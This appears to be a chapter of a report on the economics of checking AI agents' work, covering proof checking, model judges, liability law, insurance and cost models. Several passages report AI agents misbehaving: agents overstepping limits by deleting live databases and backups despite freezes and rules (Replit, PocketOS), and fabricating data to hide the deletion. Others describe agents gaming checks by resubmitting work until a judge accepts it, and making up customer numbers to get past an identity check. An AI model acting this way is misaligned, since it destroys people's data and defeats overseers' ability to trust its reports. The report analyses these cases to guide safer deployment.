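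AI has sharply reduced the labour of writing proofs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody has to read them, because a small program called a proof checker tests every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. An LLM judge doesn't offer this protection, because it can accept nonsense.

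The comparison with seL4 overstates the saving, because the seL4 proof shows that the program does what its specification requires, while the new proofs mostly show that a program doesn't crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the new proofs cover 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Since the tests already existed, nobody had to write a new description of what each library should do.

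Software can do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers errors that break the unstated rules of how a program should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Paying a duplicate invoice is an error of this kind, because the firm loses money even though the payment software runs normally.

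Claude did prove more than the absence of crashes where a full description was available. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), it showed that the Linux version of zlib, a data compression program, follows the published standard, which engineers had agreed on long before. The manufacturer has no published standard for its invoices, only the rules its accountant has written down.

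A model can translate a firm's rules into formal language, but it may get the meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote formal planning problems. The grammar was valid in 96.1% of them, but the meaning was correct in only 24.8%. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are out of date, but the danger remains because a proof checker can't detect this kind of error. It confirms only that the software satisfies the formal statement, so the firm may trust software that follows the wrong rule. Asking a person to resolve ambiguities helps. In another early test, doing so raised accuracy from 44.4% to 86.1%.

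The property can be wrong even if the translation is perfect. Suppose Claude proves that the payment software never releases more than $10,000 for one invoice without a signature. A dishonest supplier can still get paid without one by splitting a large bill into small ones. The firm needed a proof about the total for each supplier over 30 days, but it would know that only if somebody had thought of this fraud. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from writing the proof to stating what to prove, though he thinks the statement is much quicker to write.

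Specialists also still help with some of the proving. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), from the security firm Zellic, describes a proof for a program on the type of processor found in most office computers. The team combined leading AI models with expert guidance. The proof covers the finished machine code, so it doesn't depend on the software that translated the program into that code.

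### Does human effort still grow with the work?

If models take over the drafting, testing and proving, the human share might shrink to almost nothing. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that it won't as long as the work contains anything new to the agent. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions and adds up four kinds of human effort:

> human effort = specifying + checking + correcting + dividing the work into pieces

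The person has to specify only the decisions that the agent can't infer from what it already knows. Liang calls their share of the total ν (the Greek letter nu). If checking, correcting and dividing each take a constant amount of effort per decision, c₁, c₂ and c₃, the total is:

> human effort = (ν + c₁ + c₂ + c₃) × E

Suppose 10% of decisions are new and take one unit of effort each, and the other three parts add 0.10 units per decision. A task with 1,000 decisions then takes 200 units of effort, and one with 10,000 takes 2,000. A better agent might halve both figures, but a task with ten times as many decisions would still take ten times the effort. Liang compares this with Amdahl's law in computing, under which extra processors can't speed up the part of a job that has to run in sequence.

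Liang acknowledges that this proportional growth is built into the assumptions, and the paper's simulations only confirm the algebra. The real-world studies it cites don't settle whether the growth occurs in practice. In one, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, but the tools dated from early 2025, and the trial did not measure how effort changes as tasks grow. The model is still useful because it shows which assumptions would have to be false for a firm to avoid this growth.

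One assumption is that decisions are independent, so that settling one doesn't settle others. This is often false for invoices. Once the accountant has written the rule on extra castings, it covers every later delivery from that supplier. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a more extreme case, the translation of proofs from one formal language to another. People defined once how to generate the specification for each translation, and the verified work could then grow without extra human oversight. Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. But every translation has to meet the same standard, which is to mean the same as the original, and few office tasks are so uniform. Liang replies that general rules reduce the effort without changing how it grows, but gives no proof of this.

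The model also assumes that the agent doesn't learn during a task, and Liang considers this the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the chance that the nth decision is new is 1/n, so that it is 10% for the tenth decision and 1% for the hundredth. The person would then have to settle only about ten of 10,000 decisions, compared with 1,000 if the chance stayed at 10%.

Liang argues that current agents can't learn like this, because they take in new text during a task without changing the underlying model. But new text may be enough for office work. If the accountant's answers go into the specification, the agent can apply them the next day. The share of decisions that are new should then fall, though probably not as fast as in the example, because suppliers change and contracts come up for renewal.

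The assumption about checking is that a person must inspect a fixed share of the output. Whether that is true depends on whether the firm wants to limit the failure rate or the number of failures. The 299 tests that show a failure rate below 1% are enough whether the agent handles a thousand invoices or a million. But suppose the finance director will accept no more than ten wrong payments a year. The failure rate must then be below 0.1% with 10,000 invoices and below 0.01% with 100,000, which takes ten times as many tests. In that case, effort grows in proportion to the work, as Liang predicts.

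Software can do some of this checking, and Liang accepts that work that is both familiar and checkable by machine needs almost no human effort, whatever the volume. Comparing a price with a contract is close to this kind of work. A routine letter is also familiar, but someone has to read it unless the firm trusts a model to read it instead.

Liang also assumes that people know what they want before they start, which wasn't true of the practitioners who changed their criteria while grading outputs. Liang points out that the bottleneck gets worse when people don't know in advance, because they have to react to the agent's work as well as specify it.

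### When models check models

A firm saves a great deal of expert time when one model writes the specification, a second does the work and a third grades it, but all three may miss the same things. If none of them has information about the unwritten agreement on overdeliveries, the specification will omit it, the agent will not account for it and the judge will find nothing wrong. Dantas and colleagues also warn that a model that produces an unsafe plan may justify that plan when reviewing it.

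The study of code rubrics offers some evidence that better agents make mistakes that are harder for a model to detect. Passing patches scored 0.48 higher on average than failing ones for the weakest of the 15 coding systems, but only 0.06 higher for the strongest. The rubrics were therefore least useful for judging the strongest agents, which a firm would most want to buy. The strongest system's failures were partly better work, since more of them passed some of the tests. But better systems also got higher scores for patches that passed none of the tests for the requested change.

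Gerek and colleagues also found that the rubrics put correct but unusual solutions at a disadvantage. When the passing patch resembled the original programmers' solution, the rubrics scored it above the failing patch 87% of the time, compared with 76% when it was written differently. The model that wrote the rubrics might have seen the original solutions in its training data, or it might have been biased toward familiar methods. These results are consistent with shared errors, but the study did not test whether the models that wrote the patches and the models that graded them failed for the same reasons.

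The other danger is that an agent gets better at passing the check without getting better at the work, which can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad letters, and the agent can keep rewriting a rejected letter until the judge accepts it. If every version is bad and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will accept one within five attempts 67% of the time. A development team can cause the same problem by accident if it keeps trying new instructions and picks the highest-scoring version.

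Agents also try to get around checks that block them. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with customer-service agents in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When an identity check blocked them, they often made up customer numbers and tried again. The monitor caught those attempts too, so the agents mostly got stuck. The experiment used two fairly small models and nobody has repeated it. Still, it shows why a blocked agent needs an easy way to hand the task to a person.

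Using different models for different jobs should reduce errors that come from the quirks of one model. Quan and colleagues, for example, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge agents that ran on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. But a mix of models can't supply a fact that all of them lack, and models trained on much the same text may still make similar mistakes. Ordinary code is a more independent check where it can do the job. In AgenTest's runs with a cooperative customer, code did 85% of the checks.

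Spot checks by an expert are more direct. The accountant reads a random sample of accepted work to measure the judge's errors, and the same sample can reveal errors that every model missed. She should decide each case before she sees the judge's verdict, because a confident explanation might sway her. If she finds an error, she can add a rule or a test for it and use the next sample to check whether the change worked.

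Hidden tests deal with the other danger. The firm keeps some cases from the agent and from the people who adjust it, and uses them only for the final decision. Gerek and colleagues did this in effect by reporting separate results for the 415 coding tasks they had not used to tune their instructions. The rubrics did slightly better on those tasks than on the rest, so the tuning had not merely fitted them to familiar cases.

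Hidden tests become less useful as the team learns about failures and fixes them, but the accountant's normal work can supply new tests. Each month, she can set aside some of the invoices she decided herself, before the agent or its developers see them.

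## Who bears the loss when an agent fails?

Spot checks and hidden tests cost the firm money, but some of the damage they prevent may be to its customers or to people it has never dealt with. The smaller the firm's share of the damage, the less reason it has to pay for the checks.

### What makes a failure expensive

The cost of a failure depends on its size, whether anyone can reverse it, and how long it goes unnoticed. Size matters most when nobody can undo the action. K99.1FM's *What happens to your money* (2026), citing the comparison site Finder, reports that an AI trading agent sent $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip, and that the user is responsible. A transfer cap set in the account, rather than in the agent's instructions, would have stopped the payment. The invoice agent's $400 overpayment for valves is easier to correct, because the manufacturer can deduct it from the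 supplier's next bill.

A small loss grows the longer an error goes unnoticed. If the supplier bills every week and the accountant notices the error after two weeks, the firm has overpaid by $800. After a year, it has overpaid by $20,800 and may no longer buy from that supplier. Reid and colleagues note that errors in software surface quickly because programs can test the output, whereas a qualified person has to assess legal work. A long-range plan has no right answer to compare it with, and an early mistake affects every later step.

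It also matters who suffers the loss. A duplicate payment costs the manufacturer money. A payment that the agent wrongly withholds hurts the supplier, which can complain, charge interest or stop delivering. If the agent's letter to the supplier falsely blames a haulage company for missing goods, the loss falls on a third party that has no contract with the manufacturer and may never see the letter.

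### Four failures and who paid for them

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written entry in a register of AI incidents, adds that the agent made up data that hid the error. The loss fell first on Lemkin's business. Automatically comparing the records with the last backup would have revealed the deletion without relying on anything the agent wrote.

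PocketOS, a small company that handles reservations and payments for car rental firms, had a similar failure on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. The rental firms therefore shared the loss, though PC Gamer reports that the incident ended well thanks to Railway's help.

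Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. "We were running the best model the industry sells," PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote in a statement quoted by Futurism. PocketOS could have looked for the weakness before launch by trying to delete a dummy database with every login or access key the agent could reach. Any successful deletion would have shown that the agent had too much power, however well it behaved in other tests.

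The best-known case in which a customer bore the loss first is older and involved a chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. An acceptance test could have checked that the chatbot answered "no" when asked whether a passenger can claim the discount after buying a ticket.

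In the fourth case, the victims were third parties. Google's AI summaries of search results linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a Munich court held Google directly liable on 9 June 2026. These claims appeared in none of the sources that the summaries cited, so comparing each statement with its cited source could have caught them. The summaries damaged the publishers' reputations, which is harder to measure or repair than an unpaid discount.

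Lemkin and PocketOS had each written down the rule that their agent broke, so a longer specification would not have helped. They needed to restrict what the agent had permission to do. The airline and Google needed to test what their systems told people. These cases reached the news because they were dramatic or went to court, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents fail or what a typical failure costs.

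### Why unchecked work can pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a general explanation of why firms use agents without checking their work. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They compare two costs for each task. The first falls as computers get more powerful and as more knowledge becomes available to the agent, whether from public sources or the firm's own records:

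> cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

The second depends on people:

> cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before errors show / expert's experience

The delay can be milliseconds for a programming error or years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues include it because they think an expert who approves such work charges for taking responsibility for the outcome as well as for the time spent reading.

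More experienced experts check work faster, but they also earn higher wages. If a senior accountant with four times a junior's experience checks work in a quarter of the time but earns eight times as much per hour, each of her checks costs twice as much as the junior's.

A firm gains from automating a task if the cost to automate is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It can afford to check the result if the cost to verify is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety on that task. These two conditions divide work into four zones:

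| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Comparing invoice prices with contracts |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Drafting a ten-year supply contract whose flaws may take years to show |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking valve on site |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing the next finance director |

As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap to automate, but not necessarily cheap to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to get harder, because agents will take over the routine work from which junior staff learn. In the simplest version of their model, if agents take over half of that work and no training replaces it, the stock of human experience eventually halves, and the cost of verification then doubles at the same wage.

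Whether a firm uses agents for work in the runaway risk zone depends on how much of the damage it has to pay for. Suppose a company replaces some customer-service staff with a chatbot and saves $40,000 a year. The chatbot gives 100 customers a wrong answer that costs each of them $650, or $65,000 in total. Having staff read every answer before it goes out would cost $50,000, more than the chatbot saves.

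If the company had to repay every customer, it would lose $25,000 a year by using the chatbot. But if only ten customers pursue a claim, it pays $6,500 and comes out $33,500 ahead, while the other 90 customers lose $58,500 between them. The company gains from work it could not afford to verify, even though the chatbot does more harm than good overall.

Economists call a loss that falls on people outside the decision an externality. Catalini and colleagues call this one a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output looks useful and the damage is hidden. In their model, a firm that bears less of the loss spends less on checking, and spends only the minimum if it bears none. They add that one firm's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that others can use for free, which gives each firm another reason to leave the checking to others.

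### How far the argument holds

The argument is theoretical and includes no measurements of what firms spend on checking or lose through failures. Catalini and colleagues leave the full mathematics of over-deployment for a later version of the paper. The result of the chatbot example depends on the numbers chosen. With 20 wrong answers a year instead of 100, the total damage would be $13,000, and the chatbot would be worth using even if the company repaid everyone.

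The formula for verification cost is also questionable, because it makes a contract whose flaws take two years to show about 100 times as expensive to check as one whose flaws show in a week. But an hour of an accountant's time costs the firm the same for either contract. An outside auditor may charge extra for being answerable for errors, but when an employee does the check, the firm usually carries that risk itself. In such cases, it makes more sense to count the delay as part of the loss per failure. The firm can then reduce that loss by finding errors sooner, for example with a monthly audit, even if an expert's check costs the same.

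Checking may also cost less than the formula suggests. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can often check an answer without understanding how the agent produced it, as with a mathematical proof. They also expect firms to check samples when checking everything would cost too much. The sample size needed to show a given failure rate does not grow with the number of tasks. They are more doubtful about using AI to check AI, because both may miss the same errors.

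Guardrails can make some checks unnecessary. PocketOS would not have needed an expert to read every command if the agent had been unable to delete the database. Catalini and colleagues recommend restricting high-impact actions, but mainly as a backup for when oversight fails. Such restrictions may be the first thing for a small firm to try, because they often cost less than an expert's time.

Reputation gives firms a reason to be careful even when nobody sues. The model includes reputational damage in the firm's loss from a failure. This incentive works when customers notice errors and can go elsewhere. It is weaker when an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, because she may never learn why. The Munich publishers noticed Google's errors but could not punish it by taking their business elsewhere, because the damage came from what other people read.

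Contracts can assign the loss in advance. A large supplier, for example, can insist on interest if the manufacturer's agent delays a payment. Individual customers have less bargaining power. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that large US banks are warning customers that they could be financially responsible for mistakes made by AI agents. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for people whose agents make such mistakes as murky. Contracts also don't protect third parties who never signed them.

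The argument is therefore strongest when losses are small, scattered, slow to appear, and fall on people with little power over the firm. It is weaker for the invoice agent, because overpayments come out of the manufacturer's own account and the manufacturer has every reason to test for them. It has less reason to test whether the agent wrongly delays payments to small suppliers that can't risk complaining.

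### How the law shifts the loss back

Courts and regulators have mostly rejected the excuse that the AI made the mistake. Air Canada argued in effect that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this as "a remarkable submission". Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a court in Munich also rejected Google's defence that users could check the sources of its AI summaries themselves. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

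Britain's competition and consumer protection regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has applied the same principle to agents. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (CMA, 2026) tells firms that they are responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A firm that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate affected customers.

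In the chatbot example, such a fine could reach $500,000 if the company has a turnover of $5 million. Even a 10% chance of the full fine each year would add an expected cost of $50,000 a year, more than the chatbot saves. The company might then limit the chatbot to questions it can answer from a fixed list, or keep its staff. But a fine deters only if the regulator is likely to find out about the failures, and it has little evidence of them when 90 customers never complained.

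The law is less settled in the United States. In July 2026, Google failed to end a defamation case over false AI statements about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That decision only allows the case to continue. California is also suing OpenAI, alleging that 700 of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). PYMNTS points out that when test agents break into a company's systems, the victim pays for the clean-up. California is trying to make the developer pay instead.

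A firm that has to compensate a customer may want to recover the money from the agent's developer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a British panel of legal experts, concluded in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, 2026) that existing English law can largely deal with unintended harm from AI (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the panel expects contracts to be the main way of dividing liability, and negligence law to cover most cases where no contract does so.

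For a firm that buys an agent, the clause limiting the supplier's liability may therefore matter more than any general rule. For example, if the contract caps liability at a year's fees of $12,000, a manufacturer that loses $250,000 through the agent would bear at least $238,000. A firm should know how much of a loss it would bear before it decides how much to test the agent.

The panel also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Having an accountant approve every payment makes errors less likely, but it may also help the developer argue that the manufacturer is to blame for the errors that remain. The panel's statement is expert opinion, and courts will have to decide such cases.

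Liability is hardest to assign when agents from different firms deal with each other. Reid and colleagues warn that these dealings can cause failures that no single organisation's controls cover. Suppose the supplier's billing agent resends any invoice that is not paid within an hour, and the manufacturer's agent treats each copy as new. Each agent follows its own instructions, yet the manufacturer pays the same bill several times. Testing the two agents together would reveal the problem, but neither firm can do that alone.

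### What insurers exclude and cover

Insurance can spread a loss that would ruin a single firm, but ordinary policies may not cover agents. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three exclusions for generative AI that US insurers can add to general liability policies, which pay when others make claims against the firm. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A firm with that exclusion could not count on its insurer to pay if an AI summary falsely linked a competitor to a scam.

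The exclusions come from Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk's definition of generative AI, which covers any system trained on data that can create text, images, code or other content. This definition includes every LLM agent. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors.

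Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. In July 2026, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal expected insurers to adopt some version quickly, but she thought some would prefer to charge more and keep the risk. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI failures by default. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests checking other policies too, since cyber or property insurance may cover an AI failure that interrupts business.

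Cyber insurance also has a gap. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most policies assume a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss using access the firm deliberately gave it. For example, an agent given network access to fix security flaws might exploit one and expose private data. Most insurers are clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding it. But some executives are discussing exclusions for failures of one model that hit many firms at once, and some insurers may decide that an agent's costly decision is not a cyber event if the agent was working as designed.

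New insurance policies are meant to fill these gaps. Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized firms, will offer one in the United States from 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy applies when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval, exposes data, or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. It may cover money lost through unapproved payments, the cost of correcting wrong output, and runaway charges from an agent stuck in a loop. It can also cover claims by other people, including claims for discrimination or for injury caused by relying on the agent's output.

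A firm with such a policy can also use its task specification as a record of the agent's scope and required approvals. It needs that record to show that the agent exceeded its scope or skipped an approval.

*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis. In the United States, this generally means that state regulators have not approved the price or wording, and that a state's guarantee fund won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

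Catalini and colleagues expect insurance to increase what firms spend on verification. They predict that suppliers of agents will compete on their ability to guarantee results and pay for failures, which would favour companies with large reserves and good records of past errors. But insurance will increase spending on verification only if careful firms pay lower premiums. If every firm pays the same premium, an insured firm has less reason to test than an uninsured one, because the insurer will pay for much of the damage.

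To reward careful firms, an insurer has to know which precautions reduce losses. Claims Journal reports that little historical data exists on claims involving AI, which makes the risks hard to price. For now, an insurer could more easily require specific guardrails, such as a limit on the payments an agent can make, than set a fair discount for good test results.

### Compulsory testing and expensive failure

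Liability and insurance make failure expensive but let the firm decide how to prevent it. Other rules require testing whether or not anything goes wrong. The difference matters most for harms that victims don't notice. A firm whose agent unfairly rejects job applicants may never face a claim, so the threat of damages gives it little reason to test, whereas a duty to test before use applies even if no one complains.

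The European Union's AI Act contains such a duty for "high-risk" systems, including many that firms use to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Before the system goes into use, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, which is close to an acceptance test. A firm that builds such an agent for its own use can count as the provider. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products. The invoice agent would not normally fall into either category.

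Medical devices have had compulsory testing for much longer. US rules require manufacturers to verify that a device's design meets its written requirements and to validate that the device meets users' needs. But much software that only handles records is not legally a medical device. The makers of two agents that make equally serious mistakes may therefore have very different duties, depending on what they say the agents are for.

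Banking has relied more on supervision. In 2011, US regulators advised banks to have models validated before use by people who had not built them. Such guidance has less force than a statute, but a bank that ignores it may have to justify itself to its examiners. The CMA's guidance on consumer law also falls between compulsion and liability. It recommends testing before launch, regular monitoring and human checks, and warns that a firm may break the law if it does not take appropriate steps to train its agent. It does not specify how many tests to run or set a maximum failure rate.

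The EU is also extending liability. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares the English approach with the AI Act and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective software without proving that its maker was careless. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in PocketOS's position would still have to rely on its contracts.

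Liability lets a firm choose the cheapest precaution that works, such as removing the agent's power to delete a database. Compulsory testing is less flexible. It can cost a firm with 1,000 tasks a year as much as one with a million, and firms may do only what inspectors will check. But liability works poorly when a firm could not pay for the damage. If a company has $200,000 in assets and no insurance, a mistake that does $2 million of harm can cost it no more than $200,000. In such cases, lawmakers can require the company either to test the agent beforehand or to carry enough insurance to cover the claim.

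## When do the savings exceed the cost?

An agent pays for itself when its saving per task, multiplied by the number of tasks, exceeds its fixed cost. A firm will have to estimate some of these numbers.

### The saving on one task

> saving per task = human cost − running cost − review cost − (agent's failure rate − human failure rate) × loss per failure

The human cost is what the firm pays for a person to do the task, and the running cost is mostly the fee for using the model. The agent's failure rate counts only the failures that remain after any review. The formula subtracts the human failure rate because people make mistakes too, so only the agent's additional failures should count as a cost of using it.

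All the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose it costs $12 to have the accountant handle an invoice, $0.50 to run the agent and $2 to review its work. The agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, the accountant gets 0.5% wrong, and a mistake costs the manufacturer $200 on average. The extra mistakes then cost $1 per invoice (0.5% of $200), and the saving is:

> $12 − $0.50 − $2 − $1 = $8.50

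If the fixed cost is $80,000 a year, the break-even volume is $80,000 / $8.50, or about 9,400 invoices a year.

If a mistake costs $2,000 instead, the extra mistakes cost $10 per invoice, so the agent loses $0.50 on each one and the total loss grows with volume. The manufacturer could triple its fixed cost to $240,000 and bring the agent's failure rate down to 0.4%, slightly better than the accountant's. The agent would then save $11.50 per invoice, but the manufacturer would need about 20,900 invoices a year to break even.

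| | Cheap mistakes | Expensive mistakes | Expensive mistakes, more testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per failure | $200 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Fixed cost per year | $80,000 | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Agent's failure rate | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Saving per invoice | $8.50 | −$0.50 | $11.50 |
| Break-even volume | 9,400 | None | 20,900 |

Even when mistakes are expensive, rigour is therefore worth its cost only if there is enough work. A manufacturer that processes 10,000 invoices a year and loses $2,000 per mistake should leave the work to its accountant, because the better agent would cost $240,000 and save only $115,000. When mistakes cost little, the extra testing is rarely worthwhile. At $200 per mistake, the lower failure rate saves only $1.20 per invoice, so a firm would need more than about 133,000 invoices a year to recover the extra $160,000.

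### Where the numbers come from

Model fees are often a small part of the total cost of using an agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable cost of a customer-service agent in banking, and model fees at 20% to 25%. In an illustrative costing of a simple software task, *ACEM* (2026) puts model fees at about 5.5% of the total, and most of the rest pays for human review. A firm can therefore save more by making outputs easier to check than by finding a cheaper model.

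The $12 is a real saving only if the firm pays for fewer hours or the accountant does something useful with the time saved.

McKinsey also gives an example of how volume spreads the fixed cost. An agent that helps 2,500 new bank customers a year open accounts costs $10,000 to $15,000. Doubling the number of customers raises the cost to only $15,000 to $20,000, so the cost per customer falls from $4–6 to $3–4.

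*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. It modelled security teams that use a language model to help with alerts, and the number of alerts hardly affected whether a language model rented from its maker paid off. This is because the paper sets the set-up cost as a percentage of the team's existing labour cost, so it grows with the work. That may be reasonable for staff training, but it is wrong for a task specification, which costs about the same to write for 1,000 invoices as for 100,000. Volume did matter for teams that ran a language model on processors they rented, because they had a fixed bill to cover.

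The loss per failure is usually the hardest number to estimate. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) defines the "price of error" as what a user would pay to avoid one mistake. In an example about medical diagnosis, it takes the cost of a malpractice suit as $500,000 and estimates that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, which gives $333 per error. This is the price to the doctor, because it counts only what the patient recovers in court. It omits the harm to the other 1,499 patients, so the price to everyone affected could be far higher.

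If a firm can't estimate the loss from a mistake, it can calculate how large the loss would have to be to change the decision. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this the break-even defect cost. The invoice agent saves $9.50 per invoice before any extra mistakes. At 20,000 invoices a year, the fixed cost is $4 per invoice, which leaves $5.50 to cover an extra failure rate of 0.5%. The agent therefore saves money as long as the average mistake costs less than $1,100. An accountant may not know whether the average mistake costs $150 or $300, but can probably say that it costs less than $1,100.

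Lijo applies the same method to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly. They finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without it, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The tool was worth using only if somebody could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. GPT-4 is long out of date, but any report of time saved should be adjusted for errors in this way.

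*Generative AI Cost Equation* (Romero, 2026) describes a simpler test, from MIT researcher George Westerman, that leaves out the cost of undetected errors. Under this test, the cost of using the AI, adapting it, and detecting and fixing its errors should be less than the cost of the manual process. The test works if people find every error. For the invoice agent, undetected errors turn a saving of $8.50 into a loss of $0.50.

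### How much testing to buy

Tripling the budget was an arbitrary choice. To find the best level of spending, the firm has to know how quickly failures fall as it spends more. Let x be the extra amount it spends each year on specification and testing, beyond the basic $80,000. A common assumption is that each further dollar removes the same fraction of the failures that remain:

> failure rate = q₀ × e^(−kx)

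Here q₀ is the failure rate with no extra spending, and k measures how well the spending works. In the invented example, an extra $160,000 cuts the rate from 1% to 0.4%. That makes k equal to ln(1/0.4) / 160,000, or about 0.0000057, so each additional $121,000 halves the failure rate.

If the agent does N tasks a year and each failure costs L, the firm wants to minimise its spending plus its losses:

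> x + N × L × q₀ × e^(−kx)

The total is lowest where one more dollar of testing prevents exactly one dollar of losses. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

> 1 − k × N × L × q₀ × e^(−kx) = 0
>
> e^(kx) = N × L × q₀ × k
>
> x = ln(N × L × q₀ × k) / k

With 40,000 invoices a year and a loss of $2,000 per failure, the expected loss before any extra spending is $800,000 a year. Multiplying this by k gives 4.58, whose natural logarithm is 1.52. Dividing that by k gives the best extra spending, about $266,000, which lowers the failure rate to 0.22%. If the volume doubles, the best extra spending rises by only $121,000, so the extra spending per invoice falls.

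When the number inside the logarithm is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the best extra spending is zero. For example, with 40,000 invoices and a cost of $200 per mistake, the number is 0.46, so the first extra dollar would prevent only 46 cents of losses, and later dollars even less.

The formula gives the best amount to spend once a firm has decided to use an agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent is worth using. With 20,000 invoices and mistakes that cost $2,000 each, the best extra spending is about $145,000, and the agent would still cost about $9,000 a year more than the accountant.

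The loss in such a calculation is normally the firm's own, as Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, notes of a similar model for computer security. If the firm bears only a share s of each loss, its best spending is:

> x = ln(s × N × L × q₀ × k) / k

With 40,000 invoices and mistakes that cost $2,000 each, a manufacturer that bears half of the loss spends about $145,000 instead of $266,000. If it bears less than 22%, it spends nothing extra. The incentive that Catalini and colleagues described can therefore have its full effect well before the firm's share of the loss reaches zero.

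### The 37% ceiling

The security model that Farrow discusses comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), who asked how much a firm should spend to make a break-in less likely. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) restates the model's best-known result, that the best spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss for two broad types of curve relating spending to the chance of a break-in.

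The same ceiling applies to the invoice agent. If E is the expected loss before extra spending (N × L × q₀), the best spending as a share of E is ln(kE) / (kE). This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when kE = e (about 2.718). The $266,000 above is 33% of the $800,000 expected loss.

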